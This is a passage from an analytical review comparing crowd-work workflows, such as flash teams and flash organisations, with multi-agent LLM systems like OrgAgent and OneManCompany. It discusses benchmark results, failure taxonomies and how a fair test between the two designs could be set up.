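But these benchmarks mostly consist of mathematics problems, short pieces of code and brief factual answers. According to the same paper, an agent can solve such problems without coordinating with anyone, so the benchmarks can't show whether a workflow's structure is useful. Their results are a good reason to ask a model the same question a few times before building a workflow, if the question fits in one prompt, but they don't settle how to handle a taxonomy of several hundred items.

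*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared structures on a much larger scale with newer models. The researchers had GPT-5.4 design workflows for solving puzzles, test each one on 20 examples, and revise the better ones. The workers were the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, without tools, and each workflow could make at most 20 calls. Software marked the answers. Such searches normally keep only the best workflow, but the researchers kept all 28,568 that ran, across 26 kinds of puzzle. They then looked for features associated with higher scores and checked them on searches they had set aside.

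Several of the structures resemble crowd workflows. In one, workers answer separately and another instance combines their answers once. Workflows that began this way scored about 4.5 percentage points lower than the others. In a second, workers take turns adding to a shared document, much as Little's workers built on earlier answers. Taking turns did 13.5 points better than debate, in which all the workers read one another's proposals and revise their own.

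Prompt wording mattered about as much as structure. Workflows scored 11.8 points higher when their prompts were more specific and had more marked slots for the original puzzle or other workers' output. This supports the crowd analogy's emphasis on what each worker receives but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5.4 chose which workflows got the better prompts and may have improved other things at the same time.

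Cadet and colleagues had to leave out four more puzzles, all involving sliding tiles. GPT-5.4 and both smaller models scored zero on them alone, and so did every workflow.

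## Why fixed workflows failed on open-ended work

The puzzles in those experiments didn't change while the models were solving them. In design and engineering, people often find out what they need only after building part of it, so a plan written beforehand can't include those discoveries. By 2017, some researchers who had built crowd workflows thought this limited what any workflow could do.

### Six teams with a plan they couldn't change

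Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine made this argument in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They studied 22 workers in six crowd teams, each with a complex web development job and a workflow to follow. They examined activity logs, chat messages, survey answers and the work itself. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often stopped workers from changing the plan when it needed changing.

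Study notes on the paper explain how this happened. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Make it Difficult to Respond to Contingencies* (2021), the steps ran in sequence, so if one worker dropped out, everyone further along had to wait for a replacement. Workers at different stages also had little contact, so someone early in the sequence could make a design decision that conflicted with a later stage. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021) adds that workers sometimes found a better option but the workflow kept them from using it. Because each step was meant for one person to finish alone, people tended to think about their own step rather than the whole website.

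According to the notes, teams organised by role, whose members worked at the same time and could talk to each other, handled mistakes and emergencies more easily than fixed workflows did. But these teams also planned inconsistently, did things in a poor order and missed essential steps. 1Cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices* (2021) counts avoiding these problems as an advantage of workflows.

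The argument against workflows has three steps:

1. Complex work keeps producing situations that nobody foresaw, so the people doing it have to change the plan as they go.
2. Fixed workflows keep workers from making those changes.
3. Therefore, nobody can count on a fixed workflow to get complex work done.

Only the second step is based on the six teams. The first comes from earlier research on organisations and on how people work together through computers. The first step is plausible for building a website, but it could easily become circular. If "complex" just means "needing changes to the plan", you can't tell in advance which jobs the step covers.

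The second step is also narrower than the paper's title, because it is based on one kind of job, with workflows that workers had little power to change. Turkomatic had already let a requester rewrite the plan during a job. Retelny and her co-authors suggested similar repairs, which 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists. Workers could press a panic button when a task no longer made sense and send faulty work back to an earlier stage, and project managers could watch for both. Workers could also learn how the whole workflow fitted together. A workflow with all these features would still start from a written sequence of steps, so the study is good evidence against plans that nobody can change but not against planning in general.

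*Mechanical Novel* (2016) is a partial counterexample. Its story-writing workflow repeated a fixed cycle of steps, but the workers decided in each round what was wrong with the story. The stories were better than those from a more traditional crowd workflow. A fixed procedure can therefore let workers choose their immediate goal, though these workers couldn't decide that the story needed a different procedure.

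In *Self-Organizing Teams in Online Work Settings* (2021), workers who could choose their own teammates for a creative task produced better results, but they still had no say over the timing, the number of rounds or how to divide the work.

### From flash teams to flash organisations

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein had themselves started with fixed plans. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), they and their colleagues replaced microtask workers with paid experts, such as designers and programmers. A requester built the job from blocks, each of which specified the skills needed, the input, the instructions, a target duration and the type of output (Stanford HCI, *Flash Teams at UIST 2014*, 2014). The chain of blocks showed which experts the team would need and when. A flash team could turn a napkin sketch into a user-tested interactive web prototype in less than a day. The researchers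 found that flash teams needed about half the work time of self-managed teams.

Experts made harder jobs possible, but the sequence of tasks was still fixed. When the researchers tried flash teams on more open-ended goals, the teams "kept failing" because nobody could fully break the goals down into tasks beforehand. *Flash Organizations* (2017), by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, describes what they built instead.

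A flash organisation hired freelancers from Upwork, an online job market, to fill roles such as user interface designer. Roles belonged to teams, many teams had a lead, and one leader or group of leaders ran the organisation. The freelancers had never met, unlike a company's employees, who learn over time how to work with one another. The researchers therefore copied film crews and disaster response teams, whose members can cooperate on the first day because each knows what the others' jobs involve.

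The plan was stored on a web platform called Foundry, and any member could propose a change to it:

1. The member copied the current plan, including its roles, teams and tasks.
2. The member edited the copy, and Foundry highlighted the differences.
3. The proposal went to the person one level up, and everyone in the organisation could read the discussion.
4. If the reviewer accepted, Foundry merged the change into the shared plan, hired anyone it now required and notified the members.

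Programmers combine edits to shared code in much the same way, through proposals called pull requests. If someone edited a task that had since been deleted from the shared plan, Foundry sent the conflict to the reviewer.

To fill a role, Foundry emailed everyone on a list of suitable workers. The first to respond had ten minutes to read the details and accept. The median hire took 13.7 minutes, compared with 15 hours when a leader picked and interviewed someone. This speed relied on earlier vetting. To get on the list, workers had to complete a test task of one to three hours, which an expert reviewed.

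### Three projects in six weeks

Valentine and colleagues gave three outside leaders a budget, the Foundry platform and six weeks:

| Leader | Product | Spending | Changes to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical student | A tablet app for ambulance crews to report injuries before they reach the hospital | $46,191 | 335 |
| A team of card game makers | A storytelling card game with a mobile app | $6,650 | 113 |
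| A member of an Accenture technology lab | A website for planning workshops with clients | $36,604 | 118 |

Altogether, 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. They changed the plan 566 times, or nearly once per task, although a change could be as small as giving someone more time.

The ambulance project shows why the plan had to change so often. The leader hired an Android developer and asked her to plan the work. Team members then pointed out that they couldn't continue without a back end, the part of the system that stores and delivers data, so the leader hired three people to build one, each within an hour. Trials of the prototype later showed that it didn't work for the most serious injuries, and the redesign added 15 tasks. The leader also began to worry about medical privacy law. Nobody on Upwork had expertise in it, so the leader hired a web security engineer in Cairo to learn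 the rules and advise the team.

All three products satisfied their leaders, and outside experts judged them acceptable. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the organisation and how much to paying skilled people about $27 an hour. The Accenture leader reduced the scope of the website as time and money ran short. But Valentine and colleagues claimed only that a flash organisation can do this sort of work, and three successes are enough to support that.

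Foundry let everybody propose changes through pull requests, but it is less clear how well this worked as a way for ordinary workers to change the plan. Team leads, who were middle managers, proposed 68.2 percent of the changes, while the leaders proposed 22.4 percent and the other members only 9.4 percent. (The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but its breakdown by project implies this order.) In the ambulance project, the other members proposed none of the 335 changes.

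Some workers also thought that constant changes had replaced careful planning. When the work was mostly fixing small bugs, people saw little reason to update the plan and claimed bugs as they appeared.

The leaders could have hired a new person for every task, but they usually rehired people, which saved time on introductions. This fits poorly with a design based on interchangeable roles, because already knowing the project helped even when roles were clear.

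In a talk, Bernstein (2017) said the researchers now wanted crowds structured "not like algorithms, but like organizations". They kept a company's roles and hierarchy but dropped its permanent staff. In *Leading the Future of Work* (2025), Valentine and Bernstein defend that choice with the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist. Finding and contracting the right person for each job takes time and money, so it can be cheaper to keep employees. Online markets have made this faster and cheaper, so Valentine and Bernstein expect more work to move to temporary teams, with AI helping to recruit and manage them. They now use the term "flash teams" for the adaptable kind as well.

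A team with roles still needs someone to change the plan. Kim and Robert point out in a 2019 review of research on coordinating crowds that somebody has to create the roles, and that it's unclear who should create new ones when the requirements change. In the flash organisations, the leader or a team lead usually did this.

### Which obstacles remain for model instances

Some of the problems the six web development teams had are much easier to handle when the workers are model instances. If an instance fails, a program can start another with the same prompt and files, so later stages don't have to wait for someone to be hired. A program can also rewrite its own plan mid-run and brief new instances within seconds. Even Foundry's quick hires took 15 minutes, plus up to five minutes of introduction.

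Incompatible decisions remain a problem because an instance in a late stage usually can't question the one that made an earlier choice. An instance with a narrow task also has little basis for judging whether the task is still worth doing. The panic button seems useful here. A prompt can explain the task's purpose and let the instance return an objection instead of a result. The program then has to handle the objection, such as by passing it to the orchestrator or a person.

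Someone also has to notice that the plan is wrong. In the three flash organisations, the reasons for changing it came from very different places:

| Reason for the change | Who noticed | Could a model instance notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The ambulance app needed a back end | The developers building it | Yes, from the code and the description of the app |
| The design didn't suit serious injuries | People who tried the prototype | Perhaps by thinking it through, but more reliably if somebody tests it with users |
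| The poems on the game cards lacked a consistent tone | The leaders | Yes, if one instance reads all the poems and knows that tone matters |
| The card game should have a mobile app | The leaders, near the deadline | It could suggest one, but only the leaders could decide they wanted it |
| A developer had a family emergency | The leader | The problem doesn't arise |

An agent using a strong model might well have asked about the back end and the privacy rules on the first day, since the product description implies both. That would have avoided some of the ambulance project's changes without any way to adapt the workflow. The other changes needed information from outside the team, which neither freedom to replan nor a company-style hierarchy supplies.

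### Fixed and adaptive agents in 2025 and 2026

Agent developers face a similar choice between fixed and changeable plans. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes workflows, in which a program sets the order of model calls, from agents, in which the model chooses the next step. It recommends starting with workflows because they are cheaper and easier to test, and using agents only when the task requires decisions along the way.

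Companies seem to have worked this way in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies of deployed systems. In one workflow, the agent always looked up a patient's insurance coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. It could decide how to do each step, but not which steps to do. Interviews with the developers suggested they wanted control and a chance for human experts to oversee the work. Only one system could explore without such limits, and it ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

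This is evidence of what companies trusted a year ago, not of what performs best. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the performance of hand-written workflows and ReAct agents on several benchmarks, including murder mysteries, meeting schedules and trip plans. A ReAct agent repeatedly reasons, uses a tool and reads the result before choosing its next action. Each benchmark had its own workflow, and the agents used the same tools and model (DeepSeek-V3.1) as the workflows. The workflows usually scored higher, and the agents cost more to run.

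The comparison favours the workflows in two ways. People had refined them on practice problems, so the test partly measured the knowledge those people put in. The problems in a benchmark also have roughly the same form, so a procedure that suits the practice problems should suit the test too. A company that processes thousands of similar insurance claims has the same advantage, but somebody designing one ambulance app does not.

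Experience in programming suggests that such results may not last. Agentless, a 2024 system for fixing software bugs, always found the faulty code, repaired it, and checked the repair, in that order. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as showing that a fixed pipeline worked better than letting agents plan. Programmers now routinely use tools that let the model plan. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot in use on a scientific computing cluster. Scientists there used to specify the programs, their order and the computing resources in advance. An agent with a general goal can instead read the results of one job, change the code, and decide which job to run next. The spread of these tools doesn't prove that they work better than a well-designed pipeline, but it suggests that the weakness of 2024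 models at planning was a poor reason to rule out adaptive agents permanently.

Other researchers have tried to make the workflow itself adaptable. According to *DyFlow* (2025), many systems design a workflow automatically for a task, but most then carry it out without changing it. A flash team whose plan came from software is in roughly the same position. *Workflow-R1* (2026) trained a model to choose the next part of the workflow after seeing the result of the last one. The model did significantly better than other advanced methods on seven benchmarks and learned to correct some of its own mistakes during a run.

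*EvoMAS* (2026) describes a system that was asked how long Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the closest distance between the Earth and the Moon at his marathon pace. The system set up one small workflow to find Kipchoge's pace. After checking the answer, it set up another to find the distance and a third to do the calculation. Setting up workflows one at a time is useful if a search fails or returns the wrong number. But anyone could have listed these three steps after reading the question, so the example shows a system adapting its methods, not discovering that it has the wrong goal.

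The same is true of the benchmark comparisons, in which the question never changes. They can show whether an agent recovers from a failed step, but the ambulance project needed more than that. A closer test would give a fixed pipeline and an adaptive agent the same software project, then have users reject part of the first prototype. It would measure how much usable work each system kept and how much the redesign cost. To test whether a system can discover the problem itself, some runs should withhold the users' complaint unless the system asks to test the prototype.

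That part of the job may not need an adaptive agent. A fixed workflow can have real users try the prototype and then have the requester decide whether the goal is still right. *Mechanical Novel* scheduled reflection in a similar way. An adaptive agent can then work out the new tasks, which no one could have listed at the start. An agent free to choose every step could skip the user test, particularly if it's confident that the prototype is good.

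## Agent teams modelled on companies, and how they compare

Flash organisations gave freelancers roles and managers so that somebody could change the plan. Designers who model agent teams on companies also expect other benefits, and the failures of crowd workflows suggest why.

A role can focus an instance's attention. An instance whose only job is to cut wordy passages is less likely to get distracted by spelling, as one student's model did. A manager can settle conflicts, such as the one in the essay whose mascot was both a Scot and an owl. Written procedures can carry lessons from one project to the next, which should suit agents that remember nothing. Someone can also be responsible for the whole result, whereas CrowdForge could finish an article without anyone reading all of it. Avalon's plans moved towards this kind of responsibility during training.

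But a designer can get most of these benefits without copying a company. A narrow task page focuses attention, a merging prompt can include an instruction to resolve contradictions, and a final verifier can read the whole article. A strong result from a company-style team therefore supports the firm analogy only if the gain came from something a crowd workflow would lack.

### The first software companies

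Two systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, applied the idea to software development. According to *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), MetaGPT gives agents specialised roles and standard procedures, while ChatDev runs a project as a chain of chats between specialised agents. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes both as tying roles to a fixed software-company pipeline.

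This makes them more like crowd workflows than their agents' job titles suggest. In *From Skills to Talent*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) classify both as sequential systems whose agents exist only as prompts and don't improve from one project to the next. A real software company keeps its staff, and they can change the plan when they discover a problem. The 2023 systems copied the company's division of labour and its paperwork, and a requester could have written both into a series of HITs.

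### OrgAgent's three layers

Wang and colleagues built OrgAgent to answer questions, using three layers of agents:

- In the governance layer, a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer decide how the others should work on the question.
- In the execution layer, a drafter writes an answer. Depending on the plan, a reviewer may check it and a specialist may help with difficult parts.
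- In the compliance layer, a "chief solutions officer" writes the final answer in the form the benchmark requires, and a "chief compliance officer" checks only the format.

The researchers compared OrgAgent with a single agent and with a flat team, in which the same agents discussed the question as equals. The benchmarks were MuSR, which includes murder mysteries and other long stories, MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. These are the results with GPT-5 mini:

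| Benchmark | Score: single agent | Score: flat team | Score: OrgAgent | Tokens: single agent | Tokens: flat team | Tokens: OrgAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 1,603 | 13,419 | 7,195 |
| MuSiQue | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 | 2,778 | 28,479 | 11,408 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 | 458 | 15,683 | 3,245 |

With two other models, OrgAgent again did best on MuSiQue and SQuAD, but the flat team beat it on MuSR (69.0 to 59.5 with GPT-OSS-120B).

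The flat team is the most useful comparison because it had the same job titles as OrgAgent. On SQuAD it did slightly worse than one agent while using 34 times as many tokens, so the titles alone can't explain OrgAgent's gain. More discussion can't explain it either, since OrgAgent used about a fifth as many tokens as the flat team. OrgAgent's lowest-token setting used about 1,550 tokens and scored nearly as well. The main difference was that OrgAgent planned first, then drafted and reviewed, then wrote the final answer as a separate step. Crowd workflows have similar stages.

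The last step may have mattered a great deal because SQuAD and MuSiQue are scored with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. If the expected answer is "1923", then "It opened in 1923" contains the expected word but scores only 0.4 out of 1, because its other three words don't match. An officer who cuts the answer to "1923" raises the score to 1 without understanding the passage any better. Format errors can also cause outright failures. *MASLab* (2025) found that they caused 57 percent of the failures of AgentVerse, a team system, when it ran on a model with 14 billion parameters on a mathematics benchmark.

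OrgAgent also declined questions more often. It declined 23 percent of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, while the flat team declined 3 percent and the single agent declined none. This can account for at most 23 of the 32 points OrgAgent gained over the single agent, and probably far fewer, because many of the SQuAD questions did have answers. The rest must have come from answers that were more accurate or closer to the expected wording. Wang and colleagues' main experiments compare whole structures rather than removing one executive at a time, so they can't show whether the three executives contributed anything.

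### A company that hires and fires

Yu and colleagues take the company analogy much further in their system, OneManCompany, where the chief executive is a person and everyone else is an agent. A human resources agent hires staff from a "Talent Market", where each candidate is a package of prompts, tools and skills. A chief operating officer divides the project into tasks and can change the division as results come in. No task can start until a supervisor has accepted the work it depends on.

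After a project, the agents discuss what went well and badly, and the operating officer turns the lessons into written procedures for later projects. Each agent has a performance review every three projects. An agent that fails three in a row goes on an improvement plan and is dismissed if it fails once more.

When the system dismisses an agent, it discards the agent's prompts and tools but not the underlying model, so a replacement that runs on the same model may still have many of the same weaknesses.

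On PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, OneManCompany succeeded 84.67 percent of the time. The best earlier result was 69.19 percent, from a simple agent running Claude 4.5, and Claude Code scored 56.65 percent. OneManCompany cost about $6.91 per project, but PRDBench has no cost figures for the other systems.

OneManCompany differed from the earlier systems in much more than its organisation. The earlier results came from PRDBench's own tests, while OneManCompany used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its software engineer was a Claude Code agent with an added plugin, and the team included a code reviewer. Yu and colleagues credit the changeable plan, the compulsory reviews and the mixture of agent types for its results. The first two don't require a company, since Turkomatic let requesters edit the plan and Soylent had a separate Verify stage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't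 measured how much one-to-one meetings, project reviews and performance reviews each contribute. A useful baseline would be one Claude Code agent with Sonnet 4.6, the same plugin and $6.91 to spend on each project.

One of their case studies is a better argument for the company. The system built a street-fighting game, and a human tester found that the software hadn't cut the character images into separate frames properly. The managers gave the art designer a new skill for slicing the images, and the designer redid the work. Although the company needed a person to notice the fault, it could keep the skill for its next game, whereas a crowd workflow would normally repair the one job without saving the method.

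### Moving the responsibility

Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating an organisational feature. They kept a team's roles and models the same and changed only whether the chair, the critic or nobody had the label "Accountable", a term from a common business chart of who does what.

When the agents voted or debated, the program never used the label, so any differences between versions were due to chance. Within a single run, these differences averaged as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance can therefore produce differences this large in a test with only ten questions and three repeats per condition.

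In another method, the accountable agent combined the others' answers into the final one. Moving the "accountable" label from the chair to the critic raised the average score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 0.34 to 0.42, with a rise in all three repeats. But the chair ran on GLM-5.2 and the critic on a DeepSeek model, so moving the label changed which model wrote the final answer. Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which model would do better.

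The voting and debate runs don't test whether telling an agent that it owns the result makes it more careful, because the label had no effect on what happened in them. But the researchers cite earlier evidence that giving a model a persona doesn't reliably improve its accuracy on objective tasks. A job title probably won't make much difference unless it comes with different information, tools or work.

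### Teams and single agents under the same conditions

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared structures without any job titles. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and the same maximum number of steps for a team as for a single agent. In the simplest team, agents worked separately and software joined their answers together. In others, an orchestrator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both methods. The table gives the average success rate of the single agent and the relative change with two of the teams:

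| Kind of work | Single agent | Isolated agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Across all the teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3 percent. The two extremes reflect how easily each task could be divided. The financial questions split naturally into news, company filings and effects on the business. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In the team, the orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the crafting to another, and to a third the checking of an inventory that every agent could already see.

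The experiment tests the value of dividing and checking work, not the value of a company structure. The orchestrator divided the job and checked what came back, as paid crowd workers did in CrowdForge and Soylent. The isolated agents did badly, but the software that joined their answers didn't compare them, vote on them or check them. A crowd requester who skipped all those steps would also have expected poor results, so the table doesn't count against the crowd analogy.

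Kim and colleagues estimate that isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator. Those figures are estimates of extra work, based on the agents' logs. In the final results, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

They also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. But a lower success rate did not reliably mean that a team would help, since an orchestrator brought no gain in web research or command-line work, where the single agent was well below that level. Their full formula correctly predicted the best structure for 87 percent of the configurations they had set aside for testing, but its detailed measurements of coordination did little to improve its predictions of scores. It explained 37.3 percent of the variation in scores, while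 a simpler formula using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36.0 percent.

The budgets may also not have been equal. The paper describes the computation as matched but reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's token budget. That difference could explain some of the gain in financial analysis.

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested named designs instead of general structures. They rebuilt six multi-agent systems on the same software and ran them all with GPT-4.1 on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks, three times each:

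| System | How it works | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | Searches for better agent prompts | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| Single agent | Works alone | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| ChatEval | Agents with expert roles discuss the answer | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents criticise competing answers | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | A controller plans and assigns tasks | 69.3% | 8,654 |
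| CAMEL | Agents play assigned roles | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | Agents work through conversation | 67.9% | 11,635 |

The systems with assigned roles or a controller all did worse overall than the single agent. CAMEL and Jarvis used only about a third as many tokens, so they might have done better with a larger budget. A small token budget doesn't explain ChatEval's result. Fu and colleagues looked at 371 arithmetic problems for which they could compare its "Math Expert" agent's first answer with the team's final one. The discussion changed 36 answers from right to wrong and only six from wrong to right.

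Yet ChatEval scored 85.3 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, against 63.1 for the single agent. Other agents may be more useful when they can check a draft against a list of requirements than when they have to redo the reasoning. EvoAgent was the only team to beat the single agent overall, and about 65 of its 101 extra correct answers came from a single benchmark of reasoning problems. It also searched for better prompts, so its lead isn't necessarily due to having several agents.

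Jarvis, with its controller and workers, is perhaps the most company-like of the six. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need tools, it scored 46.7 percent with GPT-4.1, compared with 37.6 percent for the single agent, but with Qwen3-32B it scored 26.1 percent, compared with 30.9. Fu and colleagues ran each version only once, but the reversal suggests that a structure that helps one model may not help another.

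### How agent teams fail

Average scores don't reveal what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* explains that they developed the categories by studying 150 records closely with expert annotators, who agreed well with one another. The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

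| Group | Share of failures | What crowd researchers had already seen | What a company is supposed to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design, such as agents that disobey the task specification | 44.2% | Vague tasks, bad outlines, and workers who did too little or too much | Clear roles and procedures |
| Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification | 32.3% | Pieces that repeated or contradicted one another | A manager who answers questions and settles conflicts |
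| Checking, such as accepting an inadequate result | 23.5% | Voters who approved bad work | Supervisors who must approve it |

The last two columns are an interpretation, not part of Cemri and colleagues' study. Designers in either tradition could have predicted all three groups, so the shares aren't evidence for one over the other. The traditions differ most over the middle group, where a crowd designer would try to remove the need for agents to talk and a company designer would put somebody in charge of the conversation.

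The shares also depend on which systems the researchers studied. A workflow of isolated instances would have fewer conversations that could go wrong, but it might have more trouble merging the instances' work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of this trade-off from forecasting. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, the group abandoned a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, the later agents made a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

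Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models wouldn't be enough and that good design "requires organizational understanding". One fix to ChatDev improved its results by 9.4 percentage points. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the same conclusion but proposes redundancy and consensus, which are crowd methods. The finding that the organisation is at fault therefore doesn't show which kind of organisation to build.

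A company's methods may have more to offer when agents act for different people and keep some information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at this setting, whereas the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied had a shared orchestrator and workspace. Some failures that arise between such agents, such as never discovering what another agent can do, are not on Cemri and colleagues' list, and others get worse. Companies have long experience of contracts and divided loyalties, and so do crowd markets, where workers had interests of their own. A team of subagents working for one user has much less need of that experience.

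### A partial analogy

In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) calls agent groups a "partial organizational analogue", rather than simply a tool or a human team. Like a company, they have to divide work, pass it on and check it. But trust, careers, professional identity and a sense of responsibility help hold a company together, while an agent group depends on prompts, stored notes, tools and permissions.

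Copying a company's structure can leave out what made it work. A human manager saves everyone else's attention and has the authority to decide, while a manager agent may only add another layer of summary, which loses more detail each time. A committee of similar models may rephrase one opinion several times instead of bringing together different experience, as a human committee can.

Liu calls the overhead of moving information between agents the "contextual transaction cost". It includes extra tokens, delay, details lost in summaries, shifts in meaning, and the work of checking, and is a broader version of Anchan and Sen's handoff tax. Adding an agent is worthwhile only when the gains from specialisation, parallel work, different viewpoints and better checking exceed this overhead plus the usual computation and risk.

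Liu then simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation. Hierarchies, committees and fixed pipelines did worse than a single expert on a measure that combined quality, success and cost. A market that allocated tasks by contract did about as well as the expert. Agents that shared a structured record of the task did better, and a system that changed its structure to suit the task did best.

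These results follow largely from the costs and benefits that Liu assigned to each form, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it. They also don't clearly favour the crowd analogy. Liu counts pipelines as imitations of human organisations, but crowd workflows are usually pipelines too. The shared record resembles Mobi's itinerary.

The tests with real models used 12 runs per structure for commercial models and eight for open ones. With commercial models, a shared record scored 94.1 for quality, a single agent 92.0 and a pipeline 89.0. With the weaker open models, the pipeline scored highest, at 76.2, compared with 68.6 for a single agent. Perhaps the extra stages caught errors that the stronger models seldom made, but the samples are too small to be sure.

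Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, are more hopeful about management research, provided designers adapt it. They point out that a medical agent system can divide the work by specialty, as a hospital does, or by task, as a workflow does. Specialists can be chosen to suit the patient and can debate a diagnosis, while a sequence of tasks is easier to debug and makes rules easier to enforce.

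Xian and colleagues also borrow from organisations that work safely in dangerous conditions, which look for possible failures and are reluctant to simplify. For coding agents, they translate this into rewarding a program mainly when all of it runs, executing code before accepting a change, and having several agents examine the critical parts. These practices don't require a corporate hierarchy. They suggest that the most useful things to copy from companies may be their methods for catching mistakes, which overlap heavily with those used in crowdsourcing.

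### What a fair test would hold constant

None of these studies directly compares a good crowd workflow with a good company-style team. A fair test would give both the same models, tools, token budget and source material. It would also use the same model to write the final answer, run the same number of checks, and put equal effort into the prompts. The surrounding software would have to match too. When Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in a Claude Code workflow, it scored 66.7 percent on GAIA, 20 points more than their best team scored with the same model. That gap is much larger than most of the differences between team structures.

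The test could then vary three features separately: whether agents have job titles or plain task descriptions, whether a manager can revise the plan or a program carries it out as written, and whether agents can talk to one another or only pass on finished work. This gives eight combinations. The first option for every feature gives a pure company, and the second gives a pure crowd workflow. The other six combinations would show which feature was responsible for any difference between those two. Including a single agent with the same total budget would show whether any of the teams was worth having.

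The tasks should include some that split easily, some whose parts depend on one another, and some whose requirements change halfway through. Another test should use a series of related projects, since a company's procedures are supposed to become more useful over time. OneManCompany could attempt the series with its written lessons, while a plain workflow received the same lessons in its task prompts. If the workflow improved just as much, the lessons would explain the improvement, and hiring, reviews and dismissals would be an inefficient way to produce them.
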